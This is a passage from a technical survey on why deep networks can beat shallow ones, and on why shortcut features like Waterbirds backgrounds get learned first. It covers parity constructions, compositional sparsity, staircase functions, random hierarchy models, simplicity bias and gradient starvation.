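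In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output varies along only one direction of the input space and is constant at right angles to it. If we break the network's function into waves, each unit contributes only waves along its own direction, so their frequencies lie on a line through the origin of frequency space. Weighting the inputs by their probability spreads that line into a narrow tube. Far from the origin, the tubes of N units cover a share of all directions on the order of N·e^(−d), where d is the input dimension. Much of the target function's content is in high-frequency waves spread evenly over every direction, so covering it takes a number of units exponential in d.

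This theorem holds for almost any type of unit, however large the shallow network's weights are. For common types of unit, including the ReLU, the slope of the target grows only polynomially with d, whereas the slope of Telgarsky's sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of tent maps. But the theorem does not specify the constants, so we cannot use it to calculate how many inputs a task must have before the second hidden layer matters. Eldan and Shamir conjecture that many other functions of distance behave the same way.

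### Parity depends on the type of unit

Parity, the odd-or-even function from the previous section, is an old example of the value of depth. An XOR (exclusive or) logic gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so it computes the parity of two bits. A tree of 19 XOR gates in five levels computes the parity of 20 bits by combining pairs of inputs, then pairs of results, and so on.

Suppose instead that we allow only two levels. The first consists of AND terms, each of which checks some of the inputs or their negations, and the second is a single OR that outputs 1 if any term is satisfied. A term that leaves out one input accepts two strings that differ only in that bit, one of which has even parity, which the formula must reject. Every term must therefore check all 20 inputs, so it accepts exactly one string. Half of the 1,048,576 strings have odd parity, so the formula needs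 524,288 terms.

This looks like overwhelming evidence for depth, but it depends on the gates. Parity is a function of the sum s of the bits, and a ReLU unit can add up all its inputs at once. As s goes from 0 to 20, the output has to alternate between 0 and 1, which is a zigzag with 20 straight pieces. One hidden layer of 20 units computes it:

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − … − 2·max(0, s − 19).

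The formula gives 1 at s = 1, 2 − 2 = 0 at s = 2, 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 at s = 3, and so on. Eldan and Shamir give a similar construction that uses d + 1 units for d bits, where each unit outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it.

The zigzag is also a sawtooth, so repeated tent maps can compute it. Applying the tent map five times to s/32 gives 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd.

| Construction for the parity of 20 bits | Levels | Size |
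|---|---|---|
| OR of AND terms | 2 | 524,288 terms |
| Tree of XOR gates | 5 | 19 gates |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 1 hidden | 20 units |
| ReLU network, repeated tent maps | 5 hidden | 10 units |

Depth still reduces the number of ReLU units, from 20 to 10, or from 1,000 to 20 for 1,000 bits. But unlike the AND/OR formula, neither construction grows exponentially.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in their review *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, state that a deep network can represent parity with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one. They relate this to a theorem by Håstad about circuits of AND and OR gates. The statement is wrong for networks of ordinary units, as the 20-unit network shows. Eldan and Shamir warn that lower bounds for Boolean circuits do not readily carry over to the networks used in practice.

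Depth separations occur with different types of unit, but which functions are hard depends on the unit. For threshold units, Eldan and Shamir cite an older result on a function related to parity. Its input is two strings of bits, and its output is the parity of the number of positions where both strings have a 1. A small network with two hidden layers can compute this by detecting those positions in the first layer and computing the parity in the second. A network with one hidden layer cannot compute it with both polynomial width and weights of polynomial size. A depth separation therefore applies to a particular type of unit, and sometimes only under a particular limit on the weights.

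### Measuring weights instead of counting units

A limit on the weights can even remove a separation between deep and shallow networks. Depth reduces the number of units in the sawtooth, but the deep network has weights of 2 and −4 in every layer, and their effects multiply. The *path norm* measures a network's total weight by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adding up the products. Leaving out the constants, it is 6^10, or about 60 million, for the ten-layer sawtooth and about 2.1 million for the version with one hidden layer, so by this measure the deep network is more complex, even though it has only 61 parameters.

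In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) study which functions a network of a given depth and unlimited width can represent under a fixed bound on a measure that coincides with the path norm in ReLU networks. They prove that for functions of a single input, extra depth enlarges this set by at most a small constant factor that does not depend on the depth. A sawtooth that requires a large value of the measure with one hidden layer therefore requires about as large a value with a hundred. For functions of several inputs, they show that a network within a fixed bound cannot oscillate rapidly along any direction, however deep it is.

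Telgarsky anticipated part of this in 2015, when he remarked that an analysis based on a function's slope can hide the benefit of depth. Depth can still help under the 2026 result, because the constant factor applies only to functions of one input, and the bound on oscillation for several inputs does not rule out other differences between deep and shallow networks. For example, Eldan and Shamir's two-layer network does not need exponentially large weights.

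Whether units or weights are the better measure depends on what limits the network in practice. Nakhleh and Nowak point out that an over-parameterized network has more units than it needs, so its size may be a poor guide to which functions training favours. In some of the Waterbirds experiments, the penalty on large parameters restricts the weights but not the number of units.

### Functions built from small parts

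The sawtooth and the parity tree are both compositions of simple functions that take only one or two inputs. The position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this structure explains the success of deep networks. The paper calls a function of d inputs *compositionally sparse* if the function is a composition of smaller functions that each take at most a fixed small number of inputs, and the number of smaller functions grows at most polynomially with d.

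A graph makes the definition concrete. This one shows a function of eight inputs, built from seven functions of two inputs each:

```
x1  x2    x3  x4    x5  x6    x7  x8
 \  /      \  /      \  /      \  /
  h1        h2        h3        h4
    \      /            \      /
       h5                  h6
          \              /
                 h7
```

The output of h7 depends on all eight inputs, although each step combines at most two numbers. The graph computes the parity of eight bits if every h is an XOR gate, or the product of eight numbers if every h multiplies its two inputs. Such a graph need not be a tree, since one result can feed several later functions.

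Compositional structure helps with products. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, proved that as the number of variables increases, the number of units needed to approximate certain natural polynomials grows linearly in deep networks but exponentially in networks with one hidden layer. Sums have the same kind of graph as products, but Poggio and colleagues note that splitting a sum across layers saves nothing, because a single unit can add all its inputs. Depth only gives an advantage if the parts of a composition do something that one layer would need many units to do.

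When every input is +1 or −1, the product of the inputs is equivalent to their parity, which a network with one hidden layer can compute using about one unit per input. This doesn't contradict Rolnick and Tegmark's theorem, because the parity network only has to be correct at the corners of a cube, whereas the theorem is about networks that approximate the product at the points in between as well.

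### The bounds of Poggio and colleagues

Poggio and colleagues asked how many parameters a network needs to approximate a function to within a given error ε. They assumed that the slope of the function is bounded and that the error has to stay below ε at every input in a cube. In simplified form, with d inputs and parts that take two inputs each, their answer is:

- A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters.
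- A deep network whose connections match the function's graph needs on the order of d·ε^(−2).

For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100 million and 800. They omit constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

We can see where the exponents come from by imagining a table of values. If a function of one input has a bounded slope, we need about ten entries to store it to within 0.1. For two inputs we need a grid of about 10 × 10 entries, and for eight inputs about 10^8. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*. A deep network that follows the graph has to approximate only seven functions of two inputs, each needing about 100 entries.

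The argument also has to show that small errors in the parts cause only a small error in the whole. Suppose the true function is h(h₁, h₂) and the network computes P(P₁, P₂), where P, P₁ and P₂ are within ε of h, h₁ and h₂. The errors in P₁ and P₂ change the output of h by at most ε times a factor that depends on the slope of h. Replacing h with P adds at most another ε. The total error is therefore at most a constant times ε, and the same reasoning applies at each further level.

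That constant can be large. Poggio (2025) gives a formula for it in a chain of functions in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a short paper that lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author. If each of ten functions in a chain can double the errors that reach it, the total error can grow to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 times ε. The bound stays useful only if the functions have gentle slopes or form a shallow graph. A binary tree is shallow, since one with a thousand inputs has only ten levels.

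Smoothness also matters. If the function and its parts have m bounded derivatives, Poggio and colleagues obtain ε^(−d/m) for one hidden layer and (d − 1)·ε^(−2/m) for the deep network. (They prove this for smooth units rather than ReLUs.)

| Bounded derivatives (d = 8, ε = 0.1) | One hidden layer | Deep network that matches the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 |

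Depth greatly reduces the number of parameters a network needs when the function has many inputs and its parts are only moderately smooth, but it helps little for very smooth functions of a few inputs.

### What the comparison assumes

Poggio and colleagues show that a network's connections need only contain the function's graph, not match it exactly, so one network can serve many functions. But someone has to choose a network that contains the right graph, or training has to find the graph within a densely connected one. Using a convolutional network amounts to guessing that the graph is local, since each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below.

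Poggio and colleagues tested whether this locality is what helps by training two five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One shared its filters across positions in the usual way, and the other learned separate filters for each position. Both did significantly better than fully connected networks with two or five layers, which supports the view that local connections matter more than shared filters. However, this evidence comes from trained networks on one data set, and the theorems do not predict what a network will learn in training.

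The bound for one hidden layer applies to the hardest function among all those with a given number of inputs and a given smoothness, whether or not they are compositionally sparse, so it does not show that a particular sparse function is hard for a shallow network. A sum of the inputs, for example, is easy. Other work, such as that of Telgarsky or of Eldan and Shamir, proves hardness for specific functions. Poggio and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of shallow networks for one class of compositions. But that bound shrinks exponentially as the network grows, much faster than their upper bound on the error of deep networks, so the two bounds do not establish a gap between shallow and deep networks when the networks are large.

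Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, explain that the "best possible" limit applies to methods that choose the parameters continuously, so that a small change in the target function causes only a small change in the parameters. Mhaskar (2019), in *Dimension independent bounds for general shallow networks*, found that without this requirement, shallow networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality for many of the same classes of functions. He concludes that deep ReLU networks then have no significant advantage in the accuracy they can reach for a given size. Training may well violate the requirement, since a slightly different data set can lead gradient descent to very different parameters. The theorems of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir do not depend on the continuity requirement.

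Mhaskar also observes that the same function can have different compositional structures, depending on how we write it. He gives a formula with a logarithm, a square root and a hyperbolic cosine that equals 2 for every input from 0 to 1. Poggio and colleagues give the example of |x² − y²|, a function of two inputs with a bounded slope. Those properties suggest that approximating it to within an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2) parameters. If we write it as the absolute value of a single number, x² − y², it takes only on the order of ε^(−1). For an error of 0.01, that is on the order of 100 parameters instead of 10,000. Any estimate based on a function's compositional graph is therefore an upper limit, because another graph may need fewer parameters.

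### Efficient computation implies a sparse graph

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Poggio gives an alternative proof, and both proofs rely on the fact that a computer's state changes only a little at each step.

The proofs use a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. At each step, a head reads and rewrites one cell of a tape, then moves by at most one cell, following a fixed list of rules. Suppose we write out the whole tape as a new row after every step, marking the head's position and state. Each entry depends on only three entries in the row above: the same cell and its two neighbours. A run of T steps can reach only about T cells, so the table has on the order of T² entries. Each entry takes a few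 bits, which a fixed number of logic gates can compute from the three entries above.

The table is therefore a graph of polynomial size whose parts take few inputs, as the definition requires. Danhofer and colleagues use a smaller construction from the literature, with on the order of T·log T gates, some of which may have many inputs. They split each of those into a tree. For example, an AND gate with 12 inputs becomes 11 two-input gates in four levels.

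A neural network can copy such a graph gate by gate. One ReLU unit computes the AND of two bits as max(0, a + b − 1), and two units compute XOR as max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1). These gates return exactly 0 or 1, so errors do not build up across levels as they can with smooth parts. Poggio extends the argument to functions of real numbers by writing inputs and outputs with a fixed number of bits. A deep network of polynomial size can therefore approximate any efficiently computable function to any chosen precision.

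The property still excludes nearly all mathematical functions. There are 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of 20 bits. Describing a circuit of 10,000 two-input gates takes about 31 bits per gate, to record the gate's type and the sources of its two inputs. Circuits of that size can therefore compute fewer than 2^310,000 of these functions, a vanishingly small share. Almost every function of 20 bits is essentially an arbitrary list of about a million outputs. Danhofer and colleagues reason that the functions people want to learn are not arbitrary in this way, and are therefore very probably compositionally sparse.

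The theorem is much weaker when applied to a particular network. The graph can have as many levels as the computation has steps, so it may not fit in a network with 50 layers. A polynomial size can also be too large for anyone to build. And as Danhofer and colleagues stress, a small network that computes a function may be practically impossible to find from examples.

### Shortcuts have sparse graphs too

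The theorem does not distinguish core rules from shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a program could quickly guess the background by comparing the colours near the edges of the picture, so the theorem covers it. If some efficient program can recognise the bird, the theorem covers that program too. It also covers a rule that weighs the two cues against each other, since this needs only one more function with two inputs. All these rules are compositionally sparse, so we cannot predict from sparsity alone which one a network will learn.

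The rules could still differ in the size of their graphs. ResNet20 needed far fewer parameters to memorize colour than shape, but the smallest possible networks for the two cues could be much closer in size, or the one for colour could even be larger. The comparison can also depend heavily on the type of unit, as in the parity example, which took half a million terms with one type of gate and 20 units with another. Danhofer and colleagues note that a single function usually has many sparse graphs, and they list as an open question which of these a trained network learns. Comparing the size of a shortcut with that of a core rule therefore requires a fixed type of unit, a fixed depth and a fixed measure of size. The smaller rule is easier to represent, but experiments are needed to show whether networks of different depths actually rely on it more.

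## Why a function with a small deep network can still be hard to learn

Whether a small network can represent a function is a separate question from how many examples are needed to identify the function and whether a given procedure, such as gradient descent, can find it in a reasonable time.

A network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units can represent the parity of ten bits out of 30. If the ten bits are unknown, there are about 30 million ways to choose them. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 35 examples almost always leave only the right one. An algorithm designed for parities can then find the bits by solving linear equations. But when Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a standard five-layer ReLU network on this task in *The staircase property*, it learned nothing useful.

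### Barriers for every algorithm

Parity is hard for gradient descent but easy for another method, while some compositionally sparse functions are probably hard for every efficient method. The reason is that cryptographers widely assume the existence of *one-way functions*, which are quick to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reliably invert. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich and colleagues that if one-way functions exist, then for some polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function of n bits that has a circuit of at most p(n) gates. The theorem lets the algorithm express its answer in any form that is quick to evaluate, so changing the architecture does not help.

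The theorem rules out an efficient search, so the obstacle is computing time rather than a shortage of examples. For circuits of 10,000 two-input gates, a standard counting bound shows that about 2.1 million random examples would let a learner with unlimited computing time find a circuit that is right on 90% of new inputs.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that recognising birds is hard. Danhofer and colleagues point out that many subclasses are learnable. They also show that any efficiently computable function can be learned with extra supervision, namely training data for each small function in one of its graphs. For a parity tree, that would mean labelled examples for every XOR gate.

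### The staircase

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three bits, hidden among d input bits that are each +1 or −1 at random:

- h₁ = z₁z₂z₃
- h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The network must learn from the examples which three bits matter. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn h₂ from a number of examples proportional to d, but that number is not enough to learn h₁, even though h₁ is the shorter formula.

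We can see why by following a single hidden unit, σ(w·x), where σ is smooth and the weights start small. On the squared loss, gradient descent at first pushes the weight wᵢ in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x), where y is the label. For small weights, σ′(w·x) is approximately a + b(w·x) + c(w·x)², where a, b and c are constants. The push on wᵢ is then

a·E[y xᵢ] + b·Σⱼ wⱼ E[y xᵢxⱼ] + c·Σⱼₖ wⱼwₖ E[y xᵢxⱼxₖ],

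where E is the average over all inputs. A product of different bits averages to zero, so a term survives only if the label contains a matching product. The table gives the leading term for each weight.

| Weight on | Push when the label is h₁ | Push when the label is h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2c·w₂w₃ | a |
| z₂ | 2c·w₁w₃ | b·w₁ |
| z₃ | 2c·w₁w₂ | 2c·w₁w₂ |

With h₁, every push is a product of two small weights. If the weights start at about 1/√d, the product is about 1/d, while the random error in an average over n examples is about 1/√n. The push stands out only once n reaches about d², which is a million examples for 1,000 input bits. With h₂, the push on w₁ doesn't depend on the other weights, so it stands out much sooner. Once w₁ has grown, the push on w₂ becomes large, and once w₂ has grown too, the push on w₃ does as well. The term z₁ provides a *low-degree signal*, which is a correlation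 between the label and one input, or a product of a few inputs, that training can detect directly.

The proof by Abbe and colleagues uses the limit of many inputs, in which the initial weight on any one bit is effectively zero. Every push for h₁ is then exactly zero, and training never starts to pick out the three bits. They also give a more general condition, the *merged-staircase property*, which a function has if its products can be ordered so that each contains at most one bit that has not appeared before. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ introduces two new bits. The property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and it is sufficient except for rare combinations of coefficients. These results cover two-layer networks that use each example once, and a function without the property may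 still be learnable from more data.

Methods with fixed features need on the order of d³ examples for either function, so the extra terms don't help them. One such method is the *neural tangent kernel*, a fixed similarity measure between inputs that approximates the training of a very wide network. The advantage of h₂ therefore comes from weights that change during training and build on each other.

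The 2021 experiments show the same contrast at a higher degree. The five-layer network that failed to learn the product of ten bits easily learned the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … that ends in the same product, and it learned the terms in order of degree. Abbe and colleagues also proved that a network can learn such functions in polynomial time, but their proof is for an unusual design with squared units, trained one layer at a time.

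### The random hierarchy model

Staircases show the role of intermediate signals, but a short one does not require a deep network. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task where depth seems to matter much more. To generate an example, the task starts with a class label and replaces it with one of m allowed groups of s high-level features. It then replaces each of those features with one of m allowed groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, producing a string of s^L symbols. The rules are random but fixed for the whole task, and no group can stand for two different features, so the string determines its class.

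Groups that stand for the same feature are *synonyms*. A network that has learned to recognize the synonyms at the lowest level can replace each group with one symbol. This makes the string s times shorter and leaves the same kind of problem with one fewer level.

The training data contain no labels for the intermediate features, so the network has to use the class labels to identify synonyms, the groups that stand for the same feature. Swapping one synonym for another never changes the class, so synonyms are as common as each other within any class. Groups that stand for different features usually differ in frequency, because random rules make some groups slightly more common in some classes. For the lowest level, the differences in class probability are on the order of m^(−L/2). Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting these differences takes on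 the order of m^L examples.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed about n·m^L examples to learn the task, where n is the number of classes. At about the same sample size, swapping synonyms stopped changing the networks' internal representations. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. Networks with one hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings to learn the task. The table applies the two formulas to a task with eight classes, eight features per level, eight synonyms per feature and groups of two.

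| Levels | String length | Examples for a deep network | All possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | About 2.8 × 10^14 |

The evidence for shallow networks is weaker than the last column suggests. The main experiment varied the number of features but kept strings at four symbols, so the exponential growth with string length is an extrapolation. Depth alone was also not enough, since deep networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where their features barely change, needed exponentially many examples even when their connections matched the hierarchy.

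### What the recent theorems prove

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep network can learn these hierarchies from about m^L examples. It does not prove that shallow networks need exponentially more, so the separation between deep and shallow networks is still a conjecture. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) studies a different target, in which each example has many labels and complex labels are simple functions of simpler ones. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a third, a polynomial built in two stages from d random inputs. The first stage computes d^ε hidden features of degree k, and the second applies a quadratic function to those features.

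| Work | Training procedure | Examples needed | Main idealization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Gradient descent, one layer at a time | About m^L, proved | The network's connections match the hierarchy |
| Daniely | Gradient descent, one layer at a time | Polynomial in the numbers of inputs and labels, proved | Every example comes with all its labels, including the intermediate ones |
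| Tabanelli and colleagues | A matrix calculation for each layer, without gradient descent | About d^(k+ε), predicted | The recovery of the hidden features is conjectured |

None of these results covers ordinary training, which updates all layers at once. Training one layer at a time makes the mathematics much easier. In the proof by Ren and colleagues, each layer learns to predict the final label from only the first group of symbols at its level, with every other layer left out or frozen. This is a regression problem with a single best solution, which gradient descent reliably finds. The proof then only has to show that errors do not build up from layer to layer.

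Daniely's theorem covers the deepest targets, including some that need a number of layers polynomial in the input size. But it requires many labels for each training example. A network learning to recognise cars, for instance, would also receive labels for wheels, windows and curves. Daniely acknowledges that in practice a training example usually comes with just one of its labels.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, ten hidden features that are each quadratic in the inputs, and a label that is quadratic in those features. The label is then a polynomial of degree four in the inputs. A method with fixed features needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples, while Tabanelli and colleagues predict that learning in stages needs about 100^2.5, or 100,000. In simulations of about this size, the error fell at close to the predicted number of examples. Their proved bounds require fewer hidden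 features, with ε below 1/3, and the bound for the second stage assumes that the true first-stage features are already known.

In a 2025 paper, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues examined how depth helps gradient descent learn hierarchical targets. Tabanelli and colleagues later wrote that the paper showed deep networks learning from drastically fewer examples than any shallow model. But Ren and colleagues describe its guarantee for targets of arbitrary depth as partial and conditional. They also describe the need for depth as a conjecture.

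### Low-degree compositionality

In the successful cases, correlations between the labels and groups of symbols help identify which groups are synonyms, but compositional sparsity does not guarantee these correlations. For example, parity is a special case of the random hierarchy model, with the same tree as a typical random hierarchy. Each level has two symbols, where 0 stands for 00 or 11 and 1 stands for 01 or 10, so the class is the parity of the string. Every pair of symbols is equally common in both classes, so the labels don't help identify which pairs are synonyms.

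In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) call the missing property *low-degree compositionality*. A target has it if, along some sequence of intermediate representations, each useful next step appears as a low-degree correlation between the label and the current representation. Depth then turns one hard high-degree problem into several easier ones.

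They derive the criterion from a simplified version of training, with very small initial weights and one layer trained at a time. Each layer picks features φ of a fixed size that maximize |E[y·φ]| or |E[y·φ²]|, where E is now the average over the training data. The fixed size favors simple features, because a feature that is complicated to build from the current representation can have only a small output. A feature becomes learnable when its true correlation exceeds the sampling noise, which scales roughly as √(D/n), where n is the number of examples and D measures the number of independent candidate features.

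When the task was to tell animals from vehicles in small photographs, the features appeared near the predicted sample sizes. With little data, the simplified procedure also matched or beat the early stages of layer-by-layer gradient descent. Dandi and colleagues present the procedure as a stand-in for real training and note that gradient descent can overcome some of its limits by reusing the same data. The criterion is therefore well motivated, but no theorem shows that it holds for ordinary networks.

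### A spurious feature can be the signal

In the simplified model, the selection rule provably depends only on a feature's size and its correlation with the training labels. So a spurious feature and a core feature with the same size and correlations are equally likely to be selected, even if only the core feature causes the label or will still predict it in other data.

The rule can even favour the less accurate feature. Suppose the label is the product z₁z₂z₃ and a fourth, spurious bit agrees with it on 95% of the training examples, with errors that do not depend on the three core bits. The product of all three core bits always predicts the label correctly, but each core bit, and each product of two core bits, has zero correlation with the label. The spurious bit is therefore the only low-degree signal, with a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

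Applying this to Waterbirds takes three further premises:

- The background is a low-degree feature of the pixels, such as the average colour near the edges.
- The features that identify the bird take several stages to build, and their early stages correlate more weakly with the label.
- Ordinary training resembles the simplified model closely enough for these differences to matter.

If all three premises hold, we should expect the network to learn the background from fewer examples than the bird. The first is plausible, but none of the theorems above establishes any of the three, so the conclusion is an inference. The core feature could also be the easier one to learn, since it may have a strong low-degree signal while the spurious feature is a complicated combination of inputs without one.

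The random hierarchy proof by Ren and colleagues suggests a further risk. In the network they analyse, each trained layer represents a group of symbols by the probabilities of the labels given that group. The theorem assumes that groups with different meanings have different label probabilities, but a spurious feature could violate this assumption. Suppose a similar network learned to detect pneumonia, and a hospital's metal token raised the probability of the disease as much as a cloudy patch of lung did. The layer would represent the token and the patch almost identically, leaving later layers little information to distinguish them.

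## Which features gradient descent learns first

Gradient descent should begin to learn a spurious feature with a low-degree signal before a core feature without one. Experiments and a few theorems show how large this early advantage is and when it lasts.

### Features with different numbers of pieces

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some features are simpler than others. Each example has 50 features, each a single number. A feature's complexity is the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the label as well as possible from that feature alone. This measure depends only on the data, not on what networks learn.

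A linear feature needs one piece, because one class has only positive values and the other only negative values. A slab feature alternates between the classes along its range, so a feature with five slabs needs four pieces:

```
linear:       A A A A A | B B B B B
five slabs:   A A | B B | A A | B B | A A
```

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues scrambled a feature by giving each test example that feature's value from another example chosen at random, which breaks the feature's link to the label. The table shows how well the networks then ranked one class above the other, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance.

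| Features in the data | Simplest feature scrambled | All other features scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| One linear, 49 with five slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One with five slabs, 49 with seven slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A handwritten digit above a photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Every image in the last data set joins a zero to a photograph of a car, or a one to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images by the digit alone, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. On the data with one linear feature, scrambling all the slab features did not change the networks' confidence. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they had enough examples and units to learn them.

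A network can ignore a redundant feature without losing accuracy on data like the training data, so Shah and colleagues also tested a linear feature that was less predictive than the others. They gave 10% of the examples an uninformative linear value, which limits a classifier that uses only this feature to 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 features, which had seven slabs, still predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks nevertheless relied only on the linear feature and scored 94–95% on new examples, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had memorized many of the examples with uninformative linear values instead of learning a slab feature. The networks therefore relied on the linear feature more than its predictive value justified, since the most accurate rule would ignore it.

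However, the number of pieces may not be the cause. The slab features are symmetric around zero, so they have no linear correlation with the label. Shah and colleagues also chose the slab probabilities to give both classes the same variance, which removes the quadratic correlation. The linear feature is therefore both the simplest and the only one with a linear or quadratic correlation with the label. This cannot explain why networks preferred five slabs to seven, since both lack these correlations, but a stronger higher-degree correlation in the five-slab features might.

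Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified case with d inputs. The first, linear input equals the label, the values of the second fall into three slabs, and the remaining d − 2 are noise. After a fixed number of steps, a network with one hidden layer classifies almost every new example correctly. Its weights on the linear input are then roughly √d times as large as those on the slab input, because the slab weights have barely changed from their initial values.

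### Ensembles and adversarial training

Shah and colleagues found that combining independently trained networks into an ensemble did not solve the problem when the linear feature was noisier and the training set was small. Single networks scored about 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten, because every member relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes. When all the features had five slabs, different networks learned different features, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%.

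Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, should encourage the network to use more features, since an attacker would then have to change all of them. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten five-slab features and ten more complex seven-slab features. A classifier that used all 20 could withstand perturbations of up to 0.62, while one that used only the five-slab features could withstand up to 0.30. Networks trained against perturbations of up to 0.25 became robust by combining several five-slab features. Training against perturbations larger than 0.30 failed, and accuracy fell to 50%.

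The features a network used depended partly on its initial weights. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified perfectly using seven-slab features and continued training it on data that also contained a linear feature. The network began to use the linear feature while still using the slabs. When they mixed its weights with at least an equal share of random ones before this training, the trained network relied only on the linear feature. A network can therefore use the slabs, but training from random weights did not produce one that did.

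### Learning a feature and using it

Scrambling shows which features a trained network uses, but not which it learned first or whether its hidden layers represent a feature that the last layer ignores. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tested what the hidden layers represent by retraining only the last layer to predict a chosen feature, using data in which the core and spurious features were unrelated. If the retrained layer can predict the feature, the hidden layers must contain information about it.

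A network can learn a spurious feature first and later rely mainly on the core feature. It can also represent both features while relying mainly on the spurious one. It is a much stronger claim that the network learns only the spurious feature, and testing the trained network's answers cannot establish it.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* is one explanation for why a feature that a network learns early can remain dominant. Once that feature gives the training examples a large margin, little gradient remains for learning others.

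Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the slope of the logistic loss, which has size 1/(1 + e^m) at a margin of m. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. If a spurious feature always agrees with the label and has raised every margin from 0 to 6, the gradient on the core feature's weights is about 1/200 of its initial size.

An imperfect spurious feature behaves differently. Let λ be the share of minority examples, those in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label. Qiu and colleagues show that the best score based on the spurious feature alone is plus or minus ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 5% this is 2.94, the same weight as in the two-cue example at the start. The slope is then 0.05 for majority examples and 0.95 for minority examples, and the average push on the core weights is proportional to

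0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

When the spurious feature points to the wrong label in 5% of examples, the core feature receives 19% of the gradient it would receive without the spurious correlation. Half of that gradient comes from this 5% minority. In general, Qiu and colleagues find that the spurious correlation multiplies the core feature's gradient by 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of examples in the majority, assuming that the rest of the network has learned almost nothing so far.

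| Minority share | Score from the spurious feature | Push on the core weights, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 36% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 19% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.4% |

The weights on the spurious feature stop growing at this score because the gradients from the majority and minority groups cancel out. Both groups' gradients still move the core weights in the right direction, so gradient starvation slows the learning of the core feature but doesn't stop it.

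Starvation also does not determine which feature is learned faster. Suppose a linear model starts with zero weights and has two features that both predict the label perfectly. If the features are equally large, their weights stay equal throughout training. If one is three times as large, its weight also grows three times as fast, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. In both cases, the shrinking slope of the loss reduces the two features' updates by the same factor. The shrinking slope matters more in a network, where the weights for a complex feature have to build on each other before the feature becomes useful. By then, learning a simple feature may already have removed most of the gradient.

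### When the simple feature leaves something to learn

If starvation is the explanation, a network should learn a complex feature wherever the simple one leaves a substantial loss. An experiment in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) fits this prediction. Du also joined digits to photographs, but used four classes of photograph as the labels. In the training data, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrowed the label to two options, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

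On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, the network behaved like a decision tree. When the digit was the one that had accompanied cars and cats, 99.7% of its answers were "car" or "cat". If that digit appeared with a photograph of a dog, it nearly always answered "cat". Its overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 88% for a network trained on photographs alone, because the digit ruled out the right answer in about half the images. But it told vehicles from animals 97% of the time, so it had learned a good deal from the photographs.

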